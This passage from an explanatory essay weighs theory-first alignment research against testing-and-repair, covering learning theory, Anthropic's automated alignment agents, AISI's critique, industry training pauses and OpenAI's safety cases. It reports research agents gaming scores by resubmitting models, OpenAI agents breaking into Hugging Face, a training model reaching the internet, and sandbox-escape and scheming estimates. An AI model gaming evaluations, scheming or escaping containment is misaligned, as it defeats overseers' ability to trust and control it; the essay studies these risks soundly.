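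They found one, and its points closely resembled the fractal. Models with a closer match tended to have lower loss. This is the clearest case in alignment research of a theory predicting a network's internal structure before anyone looked for it. The prediction was also very specific, since few other theories would predict a fractal.

Part of the result is not very surprising. In the three-state example, the probability that the next letter is "a" rises steadily with the observer's belief in state A. A network that predicts the letters perfectly must therefore contain enough information to recover all three beliefs. The theory added that the beliefs are laid out so that a simple linear view reveals them. The researchers also chose the view that best matched the prediction, but a two-dimensional view has too little freedom to turn thousands of unrelated points into a detailed fractal.

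To draw the fractal, the researchers needed a complete description of the machine that produced the data, and nobody has one for human writing. The result supports the idea that training on prediction makes networks track hidden causes, but it doesn't yet let anyone calculate which hidden causes a language model tracks, or whether it forms a belief about being tested.

### How far the results have reached

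These programmes address different parts of the problem. Resolution compares the theory of learning to finding the knobs that control a model, and oversight methods such as debate to deciding how to set them. In these terms, Simplex and research on singular learning theory look for the knobs, while work on debate and its guarantees addresses how to set them. ARC's estimates could help with both, since they would measure what a network does and give training a quantity to reduce. Agent foundations addresses the earlier question of what a well-designed agent would be.

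Resolution wrote in its launch announcement that no existing theory nonprofit has yet changed how deep learning works at the frontier. It had an interest in saying so, since it was explaining why the field needed a new organisation, but the published results fit the claim. ARC's 2026 estimates are for random networks with 256 neurons per layer, and its 2024 experiments used transformers with at most four layers. Simplex's fractal came from an artificial data source, and the prover-estimator result is a theorem.

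Developers did apply the theory of μP to large training runs, and they could test its rules on small models first. A guarantee against catastrophe would be much harder to test this way, because the failures it is supposed to prevent may be too rare to observe, and a small model may not be capable of them.

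## What are the objections to putting theory first?

Most critics of theory-first research agree that understanding how models learn would be useful, but doubt that theorists can provide the kind of understanding needed for safety, or provide it in time. Others think developers already have a better way to learn what they need to know, which is to build models, test them and fix what goes wrong.

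### A thin record

Researchers have tried for decades to explain neural networks mathematically, and some of the main attempts failed. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The paper that killed deep learning theory* that Zhang and colleagues' 2016 paper, which reported an experiment with random labels, did more than any other to end the field's optimism. Theorists responded by looking for better measures of a network's complexity. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that many of the resulting bounds on error could rise as the training set grew, even though more data usually makes a network better on new inputs.

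In April 2026, Chan made a similar complaint about newer work in a review of Simon and colleagues' paper on learning mechanics. He found their case that there will be some theory stronger than their case that it will be broad or useful. He thought the research had mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew. The engineers he had talked to hadn't found it useful for language models.

Simon and colleagues had anticipated the complaint. They reply that theorists have had interesting systems to measure only since deep learning became successful, which was recent. Some of the facts that most need explaining, such as the similar representations inside different networks, were discovered only in the last few years, as models were scaled up. They add that the field has attracted many more people and that other major sciences took several decades to develop. Chan accepts that the effort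 so far is recent and small compared with other sciences. That is a good reason to keep funding the field, but not for developers to wait for its results.

A few days later Chan partly retracted his criticism, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had thought μP was the achievement of one brilliant researcher, Greg Yang, but when he reread the literature, he found that Yang had built on earlier work at Google Brain about how signals pass through very wide networks with random weights. Each neuron in such a network adds up many random terms, so its input follows a bell curve, and theorists can calculate the curve's spread layer by layer.

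For example, if neurons output max(z, 0) and the weights have variance c/n, where n is the width, each layer multiplies the average squared signal by c/2. Over 20 layers, that average stays the same if c = 2, shrinks about a millionfold if c = 1, and grows more than 3,000-fold if c = 3. Yang extended this kind of calculation from the starting weights to training. Chan now says this tradition has "made falsifiable predictions that have been confirmed in practice".

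He still thinks nobody is close to a theory that explains why large networks generalise or which features they learn. Wilson (2025) disagrees about generalisation, arguing in *Deep Learning Is Not so Mysterious or Different* that long-standing frameworks can already account for double descent and other supposed puzzles. Even if Wilson is right, these frameworks would mostly be explaining results after the fact.

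Theory has now made confirmed predictions about large models, but they are mainly about training settings such as the learning rate. Theory-first alignment research needs predictions about the models' behaviour.

### The wrong level of description

Even perfect predictions of loss and sharpness wouldn't reveal whether a model deceives its users. Chan points out that learning mechanics doesn't try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a network.

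Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare learning mechanics, which deals with quantities such as loss and curvature, to physics, and mechanistic interpretability, which deals with features and circuits, to biology. They compare the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect interpretability to connect the other two, because the things people care about are hard to express in mathematics. For instance, nobody can write a formula that distinguishes dogs from cats by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it.

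On this view, learning mechanics would help safety indirectly, by giving interpretability better foundations. Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, that circuits sit in identifiable parts of the network, and that only a few features matter for any one input. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold.

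A lie detector shows why that would be useful. Suppose a model tracks whether it believes a claim (b = 1 or −1) and whether it is asserting or denying that claim (s = 1 or −1), and stores each number along its own direction. It is lying when b and s differ. A linear probe, a common kind of detector, adds up the model's internal activity with fixed weights and flags a lie if the total passes a threshold. Unless the model also stores something like the product bs, this total has the same average over the two lying cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), as over the two honest ones, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The probe therefore can't put both lying cases above the threshold and both honest ones below it. Researchers could work out when to trust the probe if they had a theory that predicted which combinations a network stores.

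Simon and colleagues also hope that a theory of training will explain why circuits form, as evolution explains why animals have the organs they do. Interpretability, in turn, gives theorists specific phenomena to explain. For example, after interpretability researchers described induction heads and the circular features that networks use for modular addition in detail, theorists tried to derive both.

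The comparison plausibly describes how the fields could help each other, but it doesn't show that they will. Biologists learned a great deal about animals without deriving it from physics, and physicists can't tell whether a person is lying by studying the person's atoms. The middle link is also weak, since Simon and colleagues themselves describe interpretability as still largely qualitative. The objection is therefore convincing against learning mechanics alone. It is less convincing against theories that deal directly with internal structure, such as the one behind Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment, although these have so far worked only on small models.

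### Assumptions that real training breaks

Theorists prove results about infinitely wide networks, infinitely small training steps or Bayesian learners, none of which developers use. The neural tangent kernel is the usual cautionary example. Its theorems are correct, but in the limit they describe, networks don't learn features.

The solution in that case, however, was another idealisation, the infinite-width limit in which training is rich. For a few years this approach, called mean-field theory, covered only two-layer networks, and it was unclear how to extend it to deeper ones until Yang's framework did so. The μP rules derived from that framework work on networks only a few hundred neurons wide. An unrealistic assumption does little harm if the result doesn't depend much on it, which experiments can often check.

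A similar question about the amount of data arises for singular learning theory. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the finite size and high dimension of real networks limit how far the theory applies to them. The theory's free energy formula omits terms that matter less as the amount of data grows, but these could be large in practice. With a million examples, a difference of 5 in the learning coefficient changes the free energy by about 69, so an opposing difference of 100 in the omitted terms would reverse the theory's prediction. In the discussion under Chan's second post, a defender of the theory replies that scientists routinely use such approximations successfully, and that only experiments can show where they fail.

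That reply is good for a theory that predicts learning rates or the order of stages, because a wrong prediction soon shows up, but it is poor for a proof of safety. The proof's assumptions might hold in every test and then fail on unusual inputs or in a more capable model, which are the cases the proof was meant to cover.

### Building, testing and repairing

AI companies already have a working alternative to theory, which is to test models before release and compare them with earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports pre-release tests that included whether the model could help with chemical and biological weapons, whether it could automate AI research, and whether it showed high-stakes misalignment. The conclusion rested partly on the finding that Opus 4.8 is no more capable than the most capable model Anthropic already had, so experience with that earlier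 model was part of the case for releasing the new one.

Anthropic also argues that automating alignment research becomes more important as AI systems begin to build their successors, because safety research might not keep pace otherwise. In an early experiment, Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to use a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. It published a more ambitious study in August 2026.

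Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether AI agents could find training methods that fix known kinds of bad behaviour. They chose ten, including deception, jailbreaks, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how success is measured). For each one, the work went as follows:

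1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five more agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel and could read the survey and each other's results.
3. Each agent proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The method trained a small open model, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one processor.
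5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent tried again, for up to 48 hours in total.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

(new score − old score)/(perfect score − old score).

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. This mean falls sharply if any one share is low. For example, shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

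The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten failures. For every failure, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers who had published on these failures. The researchers covered seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven. For deception, the automated searches closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for six researchers' proposals.

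That comparison favors the agents because it sets the best method from each long search against an average of single attempts. Anthropic reports that the best automated method for deception did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers also couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. Taking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If 150 methods all truly closed 50% of the gap, and the scores had a typical error of 3 points, the best would appear to close about 58%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and conclude that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine.

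In another trial, closer to how a company might use such agents, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The agent could choose only the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it found a set of about 2,400 examples that brought the model's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version.

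This is good evidence that search can find repairs without a theory of why they work, and that the repairs can carry over to new tests and larger models. It weakens Biderman and colleagues' complaint that fixing models after training leads to brittle results. But one of their main examples was safety training that wore off with further training, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

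The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the methods that the study reported came from these attempts. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, which tended to reveal the cheating, but Anthropic warns that this might not be true of future models.

### Failures without a benchmark

The study's success depended on benchmarks that people had already built. When the agents worked on only one benchmark for a failure, the improvement didn't generalise. There are no benchmarks for a failure that nobody has noticed, and Chen and colleagues list this as the first way their approach could go wrong. The version on Anthropic's blog is called *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

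Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive anyone. Developers can't safely put an advanced model in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it shows about whether the advanced model is safe. People are often bad at such judgements. Other sciences correct their mistakes by trying again, but here developers might discover a mistake only after releasing the model.

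Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose one model in five is a schemer, and developers run three tests that honest models always pass and schemers pass 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, a model that passes all three has about a 0.025% chance of being a schemer. If the tests share a flaw, so that a schemer that passes one passes them all, the chance is about 2.4%, almost a hundred times higher. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to make shared flaws more common, since the agents doing the research share weights and training data. Training also rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

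Chen and colleagues accept much of this. They chose failures with benchmarks partly so that methods would be judged by benchmark results rather than by someone's opinion of the research. For failures without benchmarks, they suggest training a model to forecast the next generation's problems from those of earlier generations. That model would extrapolate from past failures, as a scaling law does from past losses, so it might miss a kind of failure that had no precursor.

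Theory could help with one of the two remedies that Bowkis and colleagues consider, which is to train research agents on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks that they can't. Someone would have to predict how training generalises, because nobody could measure it directly. AISI's research agenda, *Learning Theory*, similarly aims to turn the factors that shape learning into ways of controlling it.

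But theory has no record of giving such warnings either. No theory predicted emergent misalignment, for instance. Testing and repair is clearly ahead on failures that people can already measure, but there is not yet evidence that either approach can give reliable warning of failures that nobody has seen. The limits of testing therefore don't show that theory would do better.

### Arriving too late

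Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect a theory of training to solve within a decade. The problems include calculating the exponents of scaling laws in advance, defining what a feature is, and finding out whether networks are biased toward simple functions. Even if all ten were solved on time, in about 2036, nobody would yet have a way to tell whether a model was scheming. MIRI, which had worked on theory for much longer, concluded in 2024 that alignment research of any kind was very unlikely to succeed in time.

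Partial results can be useful before a theory is complete, as μP was. AI systems might also speed up work on the theory. Bowkis and colleagues class mathematical proof as a task with clear standards of success, so it should be easier to automate safely than judging whether a model is safe. Choosing the right definitions and deciding whether a theorem applies to a real model would still take the kind of judgement they worry about.

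If AI can do the theory, though, people may have little reason to work on it now. Simon and colleagues give three answers: the theory is already useful, people working with AI are more likely to make breakthroughs than AI alone, and people will need to understand training if they want to oversee AI systems rather than trust the systems to oversee themselves. Chan finds this their weakest reply, largely because he disagrees with them about how useful the current work is. The oversight argument doesn't depend on the usefulness of current work. It supports developing a theory that people can understand, but it doesn't show that the theory must be finished before anyone trains a larger model.

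Supporters of a halt answer more directly that the deadline is a choice, because developers could stop scaling and give theorists more time. The objection is therefore only as strong as the assumption that developers won't stop. That assumption matters a great deal to a researcher deciding what to work on, but it matters much less to the question of what developers ought to do.

### Helping capabilities

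A better understanding of training could also help developers build powerful models sooner. Simon and colleagues present this as a benefit, and their reasons for wanting a theory include better performance for the same computation and data, faster training, and less tuning. μP, the theory that developers have used most, helps them in this way.

When Timaeus, a group that studies developmental interpretability, launched in 2023, it warned that fundamental progress in its own research areas could lead to "further acceleration in AI capabilities in the medium term". It said it was asking other alignment researchers for advice and would set up procedures for handling the risk by the end of the round of research then under way. It saw a similar risk in recruiting more scientists to the field, but argued that these scientists would take an interest in AI anyway as its dangers became more visible,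 so outreach would mainly affect when they started and what they worked on.

Groups differ widely in how much they publish. MIRI kept most of the research programme it began in 2017 unpublished, which limits what others can misuse but prevents them from checking the work or learning from its failure. Anthropic released the software for its automated researchers so that other developers could use it to align their own models. That software searches for whatever training method raises a score, so someone could presumably replace the safety benchmarks with tests of ability. Theory is therefore not the only work that risks speeding up capabilities.

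How much this objection matters depends on what "theory first" means in practice. If developers waited for a theory, faster training methods would do little harm in the meantime, because nobody would be using them to build larger models. If scaling continues while theorists work, developers can use each result as soon as it appears. Results about learning rates are easy to turn into better performance. Results about how a model forms its goals would probably help safety more, but theorists have far fewer of them.

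## Can theory be developed while scaling continues?

The theory of training lags far behind current models. People can narrow that gap by speeding up theory or slowing down scaling, and in 2026 they tried both. One funder committed more than $100 million to theory-led alignment research, and OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some of their training.

### Speeding up the theory

Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and Timaeus launched Resolution, originally called Sequent, in June 2026. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads it, and it aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its research areas include debate, learning theory, heuristic arguments of the kind ARC studies, and game theory. The founders don't think any single approach is very likely to succeed, so they want to pursue many at once in one organization. They also think superintelligence could arrive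 within a few years. Separate groups that exchanged ideas every six months would manage only about six exchanges in three years.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has since awarded Resolution $160 million. Resolution can count on $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how much it hires and how much computation it needs. It plans to spend heavily on AI systems that help with the research and on small and medium-sized experiments, but not on large training runs.

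Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automation. AI agents have become much better at running experiments since late 2025, and frontier models have begun to produce new mathematics, including a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. But agents can produce research much faster than people can check it, so someone has to separate real progress from apparent progress. The founders, who write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", claim that theory helps with this.

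They reason that theory and experiment filter out mistakes in different ways. Suppose agents propose 1,000 results, of which 50 are right, and an experimental check passes 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. That leaves 45 right results and 95 wrong ones, so about a third are right. If a theoretical check has the same error rates but makes unrelated mistakes, about 40 right results and 10 wrong ones pass both checks, so about four in five are right. The second check would remove nothing if it made the same mistakes as the first.

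Proofs and experiments tend to go wrong in different ways, since a bug in an experiment's code can't make an invalid proof valid. But a proof applies only to what its definitions and assumptions cover. The founders accept that their theories will describe toy versions of real training, so further experiments can always add to the confidence a proof provides. Their argument is plausible, but they offer no measurements to support it.

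Anthropic's Jack Clark welcomed the launch in *Import AI 461*. He thinks developers can handle the failures of today's models by watching for them and fixing them, but will need better techniques before AI systems build large parts of their own successors.

The UK government also funds theory through the Alignment Project, which it began in July 2025 with a little over £15 million (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). The fund has since grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applicants competed in the first round, and the winners described in the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* work in fields ranging from mathematics to economics.

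One of the grants went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford to study which solution training will find. Silverstein and Bruno De Luca designed an optimiser called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour is meant to follow a known probability distribution. It is roughly like a ball rolling without friction in a bowl. The ball never settles, but physicists can often calculate what share of its time it will spend in each region.

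If this works for large models, researchers would know how likely training was to reach each region of weight space, which is part of what the dispute about counting goals lacks. They would still have to find out which regions contain honest models and which contain schemers. For example, if honest models took up three times the volume of scheming ones at the same loss, a method that treated models with equal loss alike would find honest models three times as often. The project will also test whether the optimiser can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions towards more complex, aligned ones.

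### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues, including two of Resolution's founders, Irving and Jacob Pfau, make a detailed case for doubting automated alignment research. They imagine a series of AI agents in which each generation helps people judge whether the next is safe. A mistake that reviewers miss in one generation can mislead people about the next.

Training against human approval can make research look much more reliable than it is. Suppose a batch of papers contains 100 mistakes of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 100 of a kind that they catch 10% of the time. They catch 100 mistakes in total and miss 100. Training then teaches the agents to avoid nine-tenths of the easily noticed mistakes, but gives them little reason to avoid the others. In the next batch, reviewers catch only 19 mistakes, so the research seems about five times better, but they still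 miss 91.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Later, agents might design the measures of alignment as well as the methods for improving them. A flaw in one measure would then affect all research that used it.

Connections between results can also be hard to spot. Suppose three papers each have a 50% chance of being wrong. The first two are independent, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. Anyone who compared the papers two at a time would find no connection, because learning that one is wrong doesn't change the odds that another is. Yet all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as if they were fully independent. A large body of automated research could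 contain many such connections, including some that involve dozens of papers.

To reduce the burden on reviewers, Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could condense a large body of research into a few new experiments. They would judge this summary by how well another agent could use it to predict the original conclusions. A good theory could also reduce the burden, since people could check a few principles instead of thousands of results. However, if one of those principles was wrong, every conclusion that relied on it could be wrong too.

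In another example from Bowkis and colleagues, developers train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent could learn to predict something other than honesty. A theory of generalisation would help developers judge that risk, but they would need it before they hand AI agents the research that is supposed to produce it.

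That circularity is less of a problem if people keep choosing the definitions and checking the assumptions, while agents work on the proofs and experiments. Resolution plans to start roughly this way, with people and models building the research together. Its founders say they are not confident this will work in time.

### Why companies slowed down

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then began its first pause, stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and putting its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also gives as reasons early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, and rapid progress in its internal research.

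A second pause came after a model in training got limited internet access on 20 September through a flaw in OpenAI's network settings. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the whole industry to slow down. He proposed independent evaluators with employee-level access, coordination between companies and governments, and international cooperation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, while critics worried that tighter regulation would protect established companies from competition.

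On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no specific incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable".

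None of the reasons given for these delays was a prediction from a theory of training. OpenAI was responding to what its models had done, what they could do in tests, and how fast its research was moving. Anthropic's delay is closer to what supporters of theory-first research want, because it came before the run and didn't depend on a recent failure. But Amodei justified it by saying that Anthropic should hold itself to a higher standard, not by predicting that a run of a certain size would produce a certain kind of failure, which nobody can yet do.

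The delays are also far too short for theorists to catch up. Simon and colleagues expect their ten open problems to take about a decade, and a six-week delay is roughly 1% of that. Much of the effort has gone into security, which engineers can improve quickly. OpenAI further isolated its training systems from the internet, and Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues and moved more than 100 additional employees into alignment, security and related work.

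A company acting alone would find it hard to wait much longer. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI reports that its September pause hurt its competitive position. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* therefore calls for shared standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

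Amodei wants similar requirements in law. He has also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic has started a voluntary 14-day version. Even 90 days is short for theoretical research. Thresholds could give theorists much more time, but only if developers had to wait for a scientific result instead of a date.

### A limit on loss

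In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggests defining such thresholds by a model's loss on text held back from pre-training. Perplexity is exp(loss), so a loss of 0.99 is a perplexity of about 2.7. A model with that loss gives the correct token a typical probability of about 37% (the geometric mean).

Pachocki lists the abilities that OpenAI noticed as this loss fell. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* also reports his comments on a model at 0.76 and on what he expects next:

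| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New abilities, but OpenAI doesn't know which |

Developers could already forecast whether a planned run would cross a limit of this kind, by fitting a scaling law to smaller models before starting the run. Choosing where to put the limit is much harder, because it is meant to guard against abilities that nobody can predict from the loss. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which loss.

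Loss also misses much of the recent progress. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because OpenAI had improved its models mainly through reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training. Scores are also hard to compare across companies, which use different text and divide it into tokens differently.

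Another difficulty is that nobody knows the floor, the lowest possible loss on this text. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the remaining error if the floor is 0.6, but only a fifth if it is 0.3. Pachocki expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger gains in ability, so a limit could be looser than it seems. Mint's *Explained* lists his comments acknowledging the measure's main weaknesses. He hasn't named a first limit or a date for one, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

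He suggests that developers should wait for a concrete advance in their ability to understand and monitor AI systems, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. This is closer to a theory-first approach than any of the pauses, although a monitor could meet the standard without a theory of why it worked.

Pachocki's forecast also challenges Resolution's plan. He thinks AI-driven research could produce a burst of advances in pre-training as early as 2027, and doubts that AI help with alignment and monitoring will keep pace. His view fits Bowkis and colleagues' observation that an agent working on capabilities can train a model, measure the result and try again, while an agent working on alignment often has no direct measure of success. Automation could therefore speed up theory and still leave it further behind capabilities.

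### Arguing for safety before a training run

OpenAI has adopted a partial compromise, in which training continues only after the company has written down why it thinks a run is safe. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for this documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. A full safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity's risk is acceptable. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI systems harder to assess than aircraft or reactors.

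Altman said that month that OpenAI already wrote safety cases before runs likely to meaningfully raise a model's abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model inside or outside the company.

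The review process gives people several chances to stop a run. A member of another team writes a dissent report, identifying gaps in the case and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

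Present theory could help with only part of such a case:

| Question | What theory offers now | What developers still need |
|---|---|---|
| Will the run be stable? | Limits on the learning rate, and rules for converting settings from a small model | Small trial runs |
| How far will the success rate rise? | A fitted curve, once the run is well under way | Results from the run so far |
| Will a dangerous ability appear? | No reliable forecast | Tests on copies saved during training |
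| Will training reward cheating? | Rough estimates of how one small step affects other answers | Checks of the tasks and graders |
| Is the model scheming? | No estimate of how often training produces schemers | Honesty tests and monitoring |
| Could a misbehaving model do serious harm? | Very little, since this is mainly a security question | Sandboxes, simulated attacks and a fast way to stop the run |

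OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depends heavily on security and on sandboxes, which restrict what the model can access. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes.

How much these precautions achieve depends on how often a model tries to get around them. Suppose a sandbox stops 99% of escape attempts, and monitors catch 95% of the rest in time. If these failures are independent, one attempt in 2,000 succeeds. A run with 10 attempts then has about a 0.5% chance of an escape, while a run with 10,000 attempts would have about five escapes on average. Developers can estimate how well the barriers work by testing them, but to forecast how often a model that hasn't been trained yet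 will try to escape, they would need experience with earlier models or a theory of training.

Theory may be more useful for now in the dissent report than in the safety case. A guarantee has to cover every relevant situation, but a single counterexample can show that an argument doesn't follow. If a team argued that training data generated by an older model was safe because filters had removed all the bad content, a dissenter could cite the theorem behind subliminal learning, provided both models had the same starting weights. If the team planned to test the model at fixed intervals, the dissenter could point out that small networks have changed abruptly between long plateaus, so a new behaviour might appear soon after a test.

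The guidelines could also give theorists something to explain. OpenAI wants its researchers to respond to a serious incident by removing or repeating parts of training to find out how it produced the misaligned behaviour. OpenAI says it will publish the conclusions, but it promises access to the original transcripts and samples from the misaligned model only to employees who request it. Outside theorists may therefore learn what OpenAI thinks went wrong without getting the data they would need to test their own theories.
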